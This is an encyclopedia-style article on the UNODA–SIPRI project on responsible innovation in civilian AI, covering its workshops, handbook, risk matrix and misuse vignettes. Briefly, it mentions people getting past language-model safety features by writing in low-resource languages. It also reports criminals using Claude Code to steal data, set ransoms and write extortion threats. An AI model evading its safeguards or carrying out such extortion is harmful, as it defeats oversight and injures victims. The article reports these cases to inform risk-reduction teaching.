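# The UNODA–SIPRI project on responsible innovation in AI for peace and security: its workshops, handbook and reception

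## Why the project was set up and what it aimed to do

Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security was an educational project for people who build artificial intelligence (AI) for civilian purposes. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament and arms control, ran it from early 2023 with money from the European Union (EU). Its partner was the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. The two organisations wanted students, engineers and researchers to understand how civilian AI could contribute to armed conflict, crime or an international crisis, and to act on that knowledge during research and development.

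### The gap in diplomacy

Governments had discussed AI and security for years, but mostly in relation to weapons. The main venues were the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and, later, a series of summits on the responsible use of AI in the military domain. According to the project's closing report, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), both remained focused on military development. Diplomats working on civilian technology largely left out the question of how someone might turn civilian AI into a weapon when they negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, because military matters were outside its scope.

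Charles Ovink, the UNODA official who worked on the project, made the case for it in *AI risks for international peace and security*, an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In his main example, from 2022, researchers took a machine-learning model that predicts toxicity to help chemists avoid harmful drug candidates, and adapted it to look for toxic molecules. It suggested 40,000 in six hours, and the researchers publicised the result as a warning. Ovink argued that life scientists have a long history of dealing with arms control experts and recognise this sort of problem, whereas AI developers have no comparable history.

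The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, built its plan for the project around the same idea. *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022) says that people in civilian AI were too often unaware of what the misuse of their work could mean for peace and security, or hesitated to join discussions in arms control circles. Much of the argument for the project depends on this claim, which the plan bases on earlier work by SIPRI and UNODA, without citing a survey or figure. The claim is still plausible, since computer science students have little reason to meet arms control specialists.

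### The basic terms

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. In the 1990s the US Office of Technology Assessment used the term for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful applications. Export control officials now usually use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. A broader sense, common in debates about technology and society, includes cyberattacks and political influence campaigns, and most of the project's examples make sense only in that broader sense.

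Misuse is deliberate use of a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. Diversion is the transfer of a civilian technology to users, such as an armed group, or purposes that its makers did not have in mind. The two often occur together. In Syria, the Islamic State acquired recreational drones, which was diversion, and its fighters armed them, which was misuse. A manufacturer's objections may have little effect by then. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed the weaponisation of its products, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and elsewhere, as Boulanin and colleagues point out.

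The phrase "international peace and security" comes from the UN Charter, whose drafters were thinking mainly of war between states. Since the 1990s, many people at the UN have also used it in a broader, human-centred sense, often called "human security", which covers the safety of people from violence, repression and want as well as the safety of states. Job losses from automation are a domestic matter in the narrow sense, but in the broader sense developers should worry about them too, at least where they could lead to unrest. The project's staff lean towards the broader sense, and their concerns include political polarisation and the poor conditions of data-labelling workers in the Global South. Almost any serious social harm can qualify under this sense, so it gives developers little help in deciding what to deal with first.

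Responsible innovation means identifying, evaluating and reducing the possible harms of a technology while people are still researching and developing it. The best-known definition comes from René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission. In 2011 he described it as a transparent and interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, with a view to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Boulanin and colleagues turn the idea into something closer to a working procedure:

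1. Practitioners identify the risks and benefits of their work.
2. They estimate how likely each one is and how large it could be.
3. They let those estimates limit or steer the design, for instance through the functional requirements of a product.

Von Schomberg emphasised who takes part, and his process needs outsiders, whereas a single laboratory could go through the three steps alone. This makes the steps easier to teach but also easier to do badly, because people inside a field may not think of the ways others would abuse its products.

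### Three ways that harm can come about

The project's staff divide AI risks into misuse, accidental and structural risks, a scheme they took from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

Their example of misuse is the 2023 Slovak parliamentary election. Just after the start of the pre-election "silent period", when parties are supposed to avoid discussing election matters in the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to talk about rigging the vote. He quickly denied that it was real, but it spread widely, and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Researchers still disagree about whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved in making it.

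Accidental risks arise without a malicious actor. A system may fail, or it may work as intended and still do damage. For example, social media companies built recommendation algorithms to show each user content that suits them. The algorithms did this well, but they also led many users into echo chambers, which made political polarisation worse.

Structural risks come from the general progress of AI and the way it reshapes economies and the balance of power. For instance, if developers openly release the data and algorithms behind the most advanced systems, they could help armed groups and militaries that would otherwise lag behind. If developers keep the technology closed, states without access may feel strategically inferior and respond with trade measures or destabilising military programmes. Boulanin and colleagues think both outcomes are plausible and that early versions of both have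 already occurred. The United States, for example, restricted exports of AI chips to China, and China's responses included a UN General Assembly resolution critical of multilateral export controls.

The boundary between accidental and structural risk is not very sharp. The recommendation algorithms could fit either category, since it takes many users' feeds to polarise a country. The scheme is probably most useful for prompting developers who have only thought about malicious users to consider accidental and structural risks too.

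The original plan was much narrower. In 2022 EU officials wrote only about diversion and misuse "by irresponsible actors", and their example was deepfakes made with generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing synthetic images. The Council of the EU approved the project on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2024 the organisers were inviting students to consider the "unintended consequences" of civilian AI research, according to UNODA's running record of the project, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). The boom in generative AI seems the most likely reason for the change, since Boulanin and colleagues describe it as perhaps the most significant event in drawing attention to the security risks of civilian AI.

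### Where the idea came from

In a 2017 report on autonomous weapons, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI and Maaike Verbruggen suggested that the government experts discussing such weapons at the UN should look into ways to prevent non-state actors from weaponising civilian technologies. A year later, the UN Secretary-General named responsible innovation as an approach that academia, companies and governments could use to reduce the risks of new technologies. SIPRI mentions this endorsement on its project page, *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*.

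SIPRI then developed the idea at length, though for military AI. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) examined how responsible research and innovation could reduce the humanitarian and strategic risks of developing, spreading and using AI for military purposes. They recommended that arms control specialists reach academics and companies through existing responsible AI initiatives and the systems that firms already use to comply with export controls. This November 2020 report had therefore already identified the later project's audience, but the later project dealt with the misuse of civilian work rather than the military use of AI.

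UNODA had meanwhile run a smaller pilot project with students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), in which its staff tried out ways of getting students to consider the wider impact of their work and talk with experts from other fields. According to his biography in UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, Ovink led responsible innovation activities with universities in cities including New York, Umeå, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore. He also wrote on AI for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which many practitioners read. SIPRI and UNODA concluded from this earlier work that any effective effort had to reach people while they were still students.

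### What the Council decided

The project's legal basis is Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269, made under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set aside €1,782,285.71 and gave the project two objectives. The first was to help people understand how decisions about the development and diffusion of AI affect the risk of diversion and misuse. Diffusion here means the spread of research, code, models or products through publication, open release or sale. The second was to promote methods of responsible innovation that keep civilian AI peaceful. The Council also wanted closer links between people working on responsible AI in civilian settings and the diplomats and experts who work on disarmament.

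The European External Action Service had split the work into three strands, which the Council took over in the annex to its decision:

| Strand | Planned activities |
|---|---|
| Teaching material | One handbook, about ten podcasts, nine or ten blog posts |
| Education of future practitioners | Four regional workshops for educators and students, one international workshop |
| Longer-term impact | Up to nine online dialogues with experts (two of them public), up to six online roundtables with companies, one public report, and events to spread the findings |

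The planners wanted the workshops to draw on the teaching material, and the reactions of students and teachers to shape its next version. For each regional workshop, they planned to pair a university in the EU with a prominent one in Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, or Asia and the Pacific. They also promised surveys before and after the activities to assess whether the teaching had value.

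The project was meant to last 36 months. In October 2025 UNODA asked for more time, mainly because participants from the Global South were finding it increasingly hard to get visas, which made it difficult to bring together a diverse group. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026 at no extra cost, so that UNODA could hold a further activity in a region of the Global South.

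### Why education and not new rules

The Council expressly ruled out creating new standards, principles or regulation, or entering areas that belong to the member states. This was partly for political reasons, since arms control is the business of governments and neither UNODA nor SIPRI had a mandate to draft rules for AI.

The project was also set up for practical reasons. Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, so officials cannot control their transfer as they would a shipment of centrifuges. Private companies lead the research and guard their methods, and the skills and equipment needed to repurpose a model are available worldwide. Border controls therefore come late and miss a lot, whereas developers decide early what to build, what to publish and whom to sell to. The project's planners described responsible innovation as a form of self-governance that could work at this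 earlier stage.

The obvious objection to relying on education is that an engineer may understand a risk and still work for a firm that gains by ignoring it. The planners were aware of this to some extent, because they put possible incentives for companies on the agenda of the industry roundtables. By the end, Boulanin and colleagues on the project staff had concluded that self-governance would not be enough without government action. Education seems easier to defend as a first step than as a substitute for rules, since even good rules depend on people inside laboratories who can recognise the problems they address.

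### Who ran it

UNODA carried out the project with SIPRI's support. The two sent joint quarterly reports, and the Council based its evaluation on them. Ovink, a political affairs officer, worked on the project at UNODA. The main figures at SIPRI were Boulanin, a political scientist who directs the institute's programme on the governance of AI, and Jules Palayer, a researcher in that programme. The three also wrote the project's two main publications.

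An advisory board of AI experts helped to guide the work, including its strategic and operational choices, but had no power to decide anything. UNODA lists six members:

- Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne Université
- Frank Dignum, who holds a chair in socially aware AI at Umeå University
- Edson Prestes, a roboticist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil
- Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University
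- Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI
- Abhishek Gupta, a responsible AI specialist at the Boston Consulting Group and founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, who died while the project was under way

Most of them were technical researchers who teach, so the organisers could test their ideas on the kind of people they hoped to persuade. None had their main post in Africa or Asia, which was an awkward gap for a project with global aims.

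### Main outputs

- **2023 to 2025:** workshops for students, and meetings with teachers, companies and other experts. A podcast and a blog accompanied them.
- **10 June 2025:** a related article by Righetti and Boulanin in *IEEE Spectrum*, on how researchers can keep their work open without helping those who would misuse it.
- **31 July 2025:** UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), for teachers, students and other practitioners.
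- **November 2025:** the closing report, which SIPRI published for policymakers and the AI community.

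## The workshops and expert consultations

From November 2023, the project's staff taught graduate students in a series of two-day workshops. They also met experts, companies and university teachers, and used what they heard in the teaching material and the closing report. Boulanin and colleagues thank more than 200 experts for their help.

### The student workshops

UNODA and SIPRI announced a series of four workshops, all in EU countries:

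| Place | Dates | Local partners | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, Sweden | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö University, Umeå University | 24 from 17 countries |
| Tallinn, Estonia | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 from 13 countries |
| Lisbon, Portugal | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico, INESC-ID, GAIPS | 18 from 11 countries |
| Brussels, Belgium | 20–21 November 2024 | VUB AI Experience Centre | Not stated |

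The numbers come from UNODA, and SIPRI gives the same ones for Malmö. UNODA published a call for applications for the Brussels workshop but does not seem to have published attendance figures. The Lisbon workshop took place outside the city, on the Oeiras campus of Instituto Superior Técnico, according to *Educational Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*, a notice from INESC-ID, one of the partner institutes.

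Boulanin and colleagues count five in-person workshops for graduate students, one more than UNODA announced. The fifth was probably the New York workshop of 8 and 9 May 2025. The European External Action Service's original plan included an international workshop where teachers and selected students would compare experiences and discuss how to spread the material. The New York meeting fits that description, though neither UNODA nor SIPRI has explicitly called it the fifth workshop.

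The partners that UNODA and SIPRI name for the four workshops are all in the EU, despite the planned pairings with universities elsewhere. The series was therefore international mainly because of its students, who came from countries including Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia, Iran, Brazil, Syria and Viet Nam. Africa had very little representation. Egypt is the only African country in the published lists for the first three workshops, although the list for Malmö leaves out two of the 17 countries.

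Visa problems made this harder to fix. The Council of the European Union extended the project to hold an extra event for AI practitioners and policymakers in the Global South, but UNODA does not seem to have published an account of it.

### What the students did

Master's and PhD students in AI, robotics and related technical subjects could apply through an online form. They needed no background in AI ethics or international security. For the Brussels workshop, UNODA and SIPRI said they would select students for their motivation and aim for a mix of regions, genders, disciplines and career plans. The project paid for travel and accommodation, required no work outside the workshop, and gave everyone who completed it a UN certificate.

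This is a sensible way to put together a varied class, but it favours students who already care about the subject over the unaware or reluctant ones the planners most wanted to reach.

The project's staff also produced model slides for three taught sessions, which give a good idea of the teaching. The first session is about risk. Students look at pictures and discuss what each has to do with peace and security. Then they form groups of four or five and spend 15 minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security, which they present to the rest of the class. The instructor also introduces two common ways to define risk:

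- Risk = likelihood × impact
- Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In the longer formula, the hazard is the source of harm, exposure is who or what it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer. If the hazard is a fake recording of a politician, the exposure is the number of voters who hear it, and the vulnerability is their readiness to believe it. Since the terms multiply, lowering any one of them lowers the risk. A social media company may be unable to stop people from making such recordings, but it can reduce exposure by limiting how far they spread.

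Both formulas work better for accidents than for misuse. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a component fails, but nobody has good statistics on attacks that have not happened yet, and attackers adapt to safeguards.

Towards the end of the session, students consider whether someone could misuse their own research, what would make this easy or difficult, and whether the risk comes from decisions about development or diffusion. The last question is useful in practice because a model that is harmless inside a laboratory may become dangerous once anyone can download it.

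The second session covers governance. The instructor asks whether AI governance is a "Wild West" and discusses the students' answers. UNODA mentions live polls at the Tallinn workshop, and this question seems suited to one. Students learn to distinguish binding law, "soft law" such as voluntary standards, and self-regulation by companies. They also learn that some rules, such as technical standards, enable a technology, while others, such as export controls, limit it. According to the slides, AI is hard to govern because definitions are vague, institutions are slow and great powers compete, among other reasons.

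The session then covers what developers can contribute through their expertise, actions and advocacy. In the slides, the project's staff recommend responsible innovation partly as a way around geopolitical deadlock. This seems too optimistic, because a laboratory can make its own work safer without waiting for a treaty but cannot stop a competitor abroad from releasing something similar.

In the third session, students practise a three-step risk assessment, which starts with mapping what could go wrong. The slides cover several methods for this, including red-teaming and the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

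Students at Tallinn and Lisbon also did a red-teaming and blue-teaming exercise, in which one side looks for ways to abuse a technology and the other works out safeguards. Engineers usually learn to design for cooperative users, so playing the attacker is probably new to many of them. UNODA describes the Tallinn exercise as "scenario-based", but neither UNODA nor SIPRI seems to have published the scenarios or the teams' answers. A teacher repeating the workshop could use the slides but would have to write new scenarios or borrow the short stories in the handbook.

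UNODA and SIPRI had already used a similar format in a week of online workshops for postgraduates, with funding from the Republic of Korea. On the last day, according to UNODA, small groups worked with expert facilitators and used a model risk assessment tool to identify the risks of a particular use of AI, ways to reduce them, and people outside the development team who should be involved.

### What is known about the results

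Neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have published any results from the promised before-and-after surveys, or a later follow-up of participants.

One student who went to Malmö posted a short note online, *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*. It lists four topics: how the development and diffusion of AI can create risks, how to reduce them, what responsible innovation is, and possible risk scenarios. These closely match the curriculum, so at least one participant learned roughly what the organisers meant to teach. The organisers also hoped that participants would go on to change a design, delay a release or raise a concern at work. Nobody has shown whether any did, and a survey at the end of the second day was too early to measure this.

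The first three workshops reached 60 students in total, a tiny share of the people who study AI. The project could have a wider effect only if university teachers used its material.

### Meetings with teachers

Project staff held four roundtables with professors and other teaching staff from STEM faculties. One took place in Lisbon on 5 June 2024, after a conference on trustworthy AI and just before the student workshop. According to SIPRI, participants discussed how to fit AI ethics and responsible innovation into existing teaching, and how to govern the misuse of civilian AI.

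Another meeting took place in Brussels on 19 November 2024, the day before the workshop there, at the annual conference of FARI, a local AI institute. FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024) describes it as a two-hour meeting at which professors, researchers and curriculum developers were to exchange good practices and look for gaps in what universities teach. The organisers were interested in training as part of a degree, which would also reach students who would never apply for a special workshop.

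The New York meetings of May 2025 addressed the same problem on a larger scale. They began on 7 May with a tour of New York University's robotics centre and a panel on how the civilian AI community could help prevent misuse. The speakers included Julia Stoyanovich, a member of the project's advisory board; Peter Asaro, a media scholar at The New School; and Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University.

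On the first day of the two-day workshop that followed, AI researchers, teachers and students discussed how to bring dual use and related risks into technical curricula, and compared teaching practices. On the second day they talked with three senior policy figures, whom SIPRI names as Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Adedeji Ebo of UNODA, and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the UN General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament.

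The organisers also wanted people working in policy to learn about the technology. One talk covered how large language models work and why they make things up. The speaker wrote that it was meant for people without a technical background. UNODA and SIPRI have described the themes of these meetings but have not named any university that changed a course as a result.

### Expert dialogues and industry roundtables

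The staff consulted specialists in seven thematic dialogues. At the first, on 13 and 14 September 2023, 15 experts from industry, academia, civil society and government met online under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023), they mapped ways to misuse civilian AI and considered how much the AI community knew about them. They also pointed to structural risks and said that physical, digital and political risks were converging. This discussion of structural risks took place two months before the first student workshop and may have helped to widen the project beyond deliberate misuse.

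SIPRI originally announced this meeting as the first of two. The staff eventually held seven dialogues and two public panels, reaching the planned maximum of nine events. One public event, in May 2024, covered what the AI community could learn from the biotechnology industry about preventing misuse. Another, a panel at the UN in October 2024, presented the project to diplomats.

The six roundtables with companies were closed to the public. The planners wanted companies to discuss incentives, the legal environment for AI, and ways to build on their existing risk assessment and compliance procedures. Closing the meetings probably helped companies speak frankly about their weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check how representative the companies were.

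### The expert poll

During the dialogues, Boulanin and colleagues asked experts to rate their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5, with 5 the highest. They asked how concerned the experts were "with the use of AI to support or carry out cyber-attacks", and put the same question about physical attacks. The political question covered efforts "with political purposes, such as surveillance, deception, persuasion". The answers were as follows:

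| Type of misuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 4.9 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Physical attacks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 3.7 |

Political misuse clearly received the highest rating, but the wording may have raised it. Surveillance, deception and persuasion form a broad category that includes things governments do to their own citizens, while an "attack" is narrower. Someone very worried about surveillance but hardly at all about deepfakes could still have answered 5.

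The experts also chose the option that best described how the latest generative AI had affected threats in each domain. Boulanin and colleagues based the options on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others.

| Effect of generative AI | Digital | Political | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-changing: introduces new threats | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Not game-changing: mainly expands existing threats | 4 | 6 | 5 |
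| Not game-changing: alters the typical character of threats | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Answers | 14 | 15 | 11 |

Expanding a threat could mean that more people can carry out an attack, or that they can do it faster or against more targets. Altering its character could mean that an attack becomes more effective, more precisely targeted or harder to trace. An expert could therefore answer "not game-changing" and still think that AI had made the threat much worse. Only 11 people answered for the physical domain, and they disagreed the most.

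Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the experts saw the greatest change in the digital domain, with the political domain close behind. The difference is only one person, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. The contrast in the ratings is more reliable, since 14 people gave political misuse the top score and only one gave it to physical attacks.

Even that result covers only people whom the project's staff invited, and people who accept an invitation to discuss the misuse of AI are likely to be worried about it already. Nobody gave anything a score of 0 or 1. The closing report also does not show when during the project participants answered, and "the latest advances in generative AI" meant something quite different in 2023 than in 2025. The poll is a reasonable record of what worried the project's advisers, but it cannot show what AI experts in general think or how large the risks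 are.

### Familiarity bias

When the experts discussed the results, their backgrounds seemed to influence their judgement. Boulanin and colleagues call this "familiarity bias". AI specialists tended to emphasise what a new system lets an attacker do. Specialists in fields that AI might affect tended to compare AI with earlier technologies and to find the net change smaller.

Their clearest example, taken from the published literature, is biological weapons. AI researchers often worry that a model could give people the knowledge to design or acquire such a weapon. Biosecurity experts are more likely to reply that lack of knowledge is only one obstacle. An attacker also needs the intent, the money and the practical ability, and biological weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to produce.

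Boulanin and colleagues see a similar pattern for accidental and structural risks, on which the experts were much more divided. Experts from the Global North more often raise the loss of human control over AI or the mass replacement of workers. Those who come from or study the Global South often prioritize inequality and the social and environmental damage that AI already does. Funding may reinforce this pattern. Boulanin and colleagues cite an estimate that philanthropists spent $110–130 million in 2024 on speculative existential risks from advanced AI, though the figure comes from a market research website and is probably rough.

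The explanation is plausible, but the poll cannot confirm it because the published answers are not broken down by profession or region. "Bias" may also be the wrong word in some cases. A biosecurity expert who doubts that a chatbot changes much may know more about how hard it is to grow a pathogen, while an AI researcher may know more about how quickly models are improving, so each could be right about part of the problem.

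Boulanin and colleagues think such disagreements need not delay action, since developers can use the same responsible innovation practices against many risks. This is fair for general habits, such as testing a system before release. But a small team with a week to spend on safety still has to choose what to test for, and if its members all have the same training, they may all overlook the same risks.

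## The handbook, its method and its vignettes

Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer drew on the workshops to write the project's handbook, which UNODA published in July 2025 as number 45 in its Occasional Papers series. UNODA offers it as course material and for individual reading. Ovink writes in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, a post on the project's blog, that AI experts, academics and PhD students met to review and validate the handbook.

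The print edition has 75 pages. A chapter on rules and institutions, *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025), takes up pages 25 to 42. The practical guide, *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is on pages 43 to 63. The first 24 pages probably cover the risks, because the three taught sessions go from risk to governance to practice.

The handbook gives governance almost as much space as practice. The governance material is useful even to readers who mainly want to know what to do, because one option in the method is to hand a problem to somebody else, and engineers can't do that well unless they know which institutions exist.

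### The risk assessment, step by step

The handbook includes what Ovink calls "a risk management framework and tool". The third taught session presents a "risk assessment framework", which is probably much the same thing. The session's slides reduce it to three steps. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), which was supported by the same EU decision, describes a very similar procedure for robotics in more detail.

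The first step is to map what could go wrong when people develop, release or misuse a technology. Besides red-teaming and fault trees, the slides list three methods. An event tree starts from a single event and follows its possible consequences. A fishbone diagram groups possible causes. In the Delphi technique, experts give their opinions separately over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others said.

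At this stage, Righetti and Boulanin also ask how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Likelihood depends partly on how mature the work is. A tested and documented software package is much easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. The type of research matters too, since work on robot swarms is more useful to an attacker than work on surgical robots. Likelihood also depends on who can get the work and in what form. To judge severity, a team considers who or what would suffer, how widely and how often, and whether the misuse would cause the harm directly or indirectly.

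Some organisations already have people who do part of this. *Reducing AI misuse risks*, another post on the project's blog, points to the compliance officers who make sure companies and universities follow export controls. These officers commonly use "technology readiness levels" to separate basic from applied research, and have experience of checking who a customer is. Kolja Brockmann, who wrote the post and co-wrote SIPRI's 2020 report, says they often have no contact with their own organisation's ethics board.

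Step two is to decide whether the risk is tolerable. There are four options:

| Option | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Accept | Releases the work without special measures |
| Mitigate | Makes misuse less likely or limits the damage |
| Avoid | Stops development, pauses it or does not publish |
| Transfer | Alerts peers, the wider community or the authorities |

In this method, "transfer" means telling someone else about the problem, whereas in business it usually means paying someone else to bear a loss, as with insurance. A warning reduces the risk only if the person who receives it can act on it and does. A team in a hurry could easily email a ministry and assume it had dealt with the risk.

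The slides describe acceptance as unlikely for risks to peace and security. This is hard to square with the project's very broad idea of peace and security, since almost any AI system carries some small risk of social harm and a team can't mitigate all of them. Righetti and Boulanin are more practical and allow a team to accept low risks. They suggest a risk matrix, in which the team rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

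| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| 2 (medium) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| 3 (high) | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

The key to the matrix doesn't quite match the cells. It puts scores of 1 to 3 in the low band, although the cells with a 3 are labelled "medium", and it puts 6 in both the medium and the high band. This looks like a slip, but it affects the cases that matter most. An unlikely catastrophe scores 3, so it needs some action according to its cell but may need none according to the key.

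A deeper problem with the multiplication is that a severity of 3 isn't three times as bad as a severity of 1. If 1 stands for a nuisance and 3 for a massacre, a frequent nuisance and a rare massacre get the same score. The matrix is useful for making a team state its assumptions, but the team shouldn't use the scores to settle disagreements.

The third step is to choose who acts and how. The slides divide mitigation into technical fixes, diffusion fixes and "other". A technical fix changes the product, for example by adding geofencing, which stops a device from working in certain places, or tools that detect misuse. A diffusion fix changes who gets the work or how much of it they get. If the team can't deal with the risk alone, it can refer the matter "horizontally" to peers or "vertically" to its institution, the government or lawmakers.

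The slides recommend involving outsiders such as users, ethicists and lawmakers throughout. This matters even for technical work. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of people getting round the safety features of language models by writing in languages for which the models had little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A team that tests its safeguards only in English could do all three steps conscientiously and still miss this weakness.

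### Civilian drones: one case worked through

A vignette is a short story that shows how a harm could come about and gives students something to discuss. This section uses four suitable cases from the closing report by Boulanin and colleagues instead of the handbook's own vignettes.

The first is about diversion. Drones built for farming or professional photography increasingly include AI that lets them navigate on their own and identify and track people and objects. Armies and armed groups have been quick to use these features in combat.

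Boulanin and colleagues accept that people can turn almost anything to violent ends, and recall that ten years earlier Toyota's pick-up trucks had become the Islamic State's vehicles of choice. They argue that AI is different because it lets less skilled people do sophisticated harm, lets them do it on a larger scale, and may create new kinds of harm. The first two points apply fairly well to drones. Drones also differ from trucks because their software can take account of where they are and what they are following, which gives their designers options that a truck company doesn't have.

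Suppose a team has written tracking software for such a drone and wants to publish the code. The three steps might go as follows.

1. **What could go wrong?** Righetti and Boulanin think it is easy to foresee that open-source software for visual navigation could help with surveillance and drone strikes. There is also a close precedent in Betaflight, an open-source program for flying drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use in attack drones. If the team's code works well and runs on cheap hardware, a likelihood of 3 seems right. People could die, and not just once, so severity is also 3.
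2. **Is the risk tolerable?** A score of 9 rules out acceptance. The team could avoid the risk by keeping the code to itself, but farmers and other researchers would lose a useful tool, and armed groups might simply use another program. Mitigation combined with transfer is probably the best choice.
3. **Who acts, and how?** The team could publish the part that tracks crops and leave out the part that tracks people. It could give the full version only to users who identify themselves and state their purpose, under a licence that forbids weaponisation. It could also tell other drone developers and the export control authorities what it has found.

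Geofencing is of limited help here because a competent programmer with the source code can remove it. Technical fixes to open software therefore depend heavily on measures to control how the software spreads.

The case also shows that the method can't settle whether a particular military use is misuse. Brockmann notes that people in the field don't generally treat military use as misuse in itself, and many people would be glad to see their code help Ukrainians defend their country. The same download could help an army repel an invasion or help a militia attack a village. The matrix gives a single score covering both, so the team has to decide for itself who should have the technology.

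Diversion can also begin with an ordinary decision. Leonard Günzel, who works on underwater robots, writes in *Yellow vs Grey Robots* on the project's blog that researchers paint their robots yellow, while military ones are grey. A colleague once remarked that the project partner could "just paint it grey and sell it to the military". This was only a figure of speech, but it made Günzel wonder what the robot could be used for, a question that had never come up in Günzel's engineering degree. It would have been more useful to ask it before signing the contract with the partner.

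### Misuse and escalation

The closing report gives three examples of misuse, one each from the political, cyber and physical domains. The drones are the physical example, and the faked recording before Slovakia's 2023 election is the political one. The recording appeared during the pre-election silence, when it was harder to debate publicly. Makers of voice-imitation software could have made the attack less effective by requiring proof that a speaker had agreed to be imitated, and social media companies could have helped by preparing a fast procedure for suspected fakes. Both would have had to decide on these measures well before the campaign, and once the recording appeared, only the social media companies could still do much.

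The cyber example dates from August 2025, when Anthropic, a US AI company, reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort money from the victims. Boulanin and colleagues say that the criminals used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, to plan and carry out parts of the operation. The AI chose which data to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the threats. Boulanin and colleagues are most worried that this work would once have required a skilled team.

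The most important decision here was about diffusion. Anthropic runs Claude on a service it controls, so it can look for suspicious use and close accounts, although that didn't prevent the thefts in this case. If criminals do the same with a downloaded model, its developer will probably never know.

The escalation case is hypothetical and begins with no malicious actor. Chatbots' mistakes accumulate online, so people find it harder to know what is true, and they come to trust their government's information less. Then a cyber incident paralyses a large part of the economy. Officials try to calm the public, but many people don't believe them. Politicians blame a particular state and call for action against it, perhaps before anyone has established who was responsible.

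It's much harder to find a decision that would have changed this outcome. A developer could make a chatbot more accurate or have it admit uncertainty, but no single chatbot pollutes a country's information. Governments could agree in advance on how to investigate and communicate after an incident. For an individual engineer, the method mostly leads to transfer here, and it's not clear to whom.

This story is still much more useful for teaching than a list of risk categories would be. It connects an ordinary technical fault to an international crisis in steps that a student can examine one by one, and it shows that harm doesn't require a malicious user.

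But neither this story nor the real cases show how likely such harm is. For the story to come true, at least four things must happen: a major incident, widespread disbelief, blame that falls on one state, and a government that gives in to the pressure. If each had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Each added detail makes a story more vivid and so easier to believe, but also less probable.

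The problem with the real cases is that people remember them because something went wrong. To estimate how likely such outcomes are, a team would also need to know how many faked recordings, unlike the Slovak one, had no effect, and how many open-source programs, unlike Betaflight, never interested an army. Righetti and Boulanin propose that robotics organisations systematically record cases of dual use and misuse. That would be a good start, but it would still leave out the uneventful releases.

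### The dispute over open release

The method is hardest to apply to deciding whether to release code or a trained model openly, because open release has large benefits and nobody can reliably take back what others have copied.

In *Navigating the dual use dilemma* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025), Righetti and Boulanin make a strong case for openness. Free papers, software and teaching material let researchers check and build on one another's work, and let people outside rich institutions take part. Much of robotics relies on the Robot Operating System, a shared set of open-source software. They write that losing such resources would be "devastating" to the field. In *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models* (2025), a post on the project's blog, Samuel Segun adds that open models cost little, users can adapt them, and outsiders can inspect them and fix faults.

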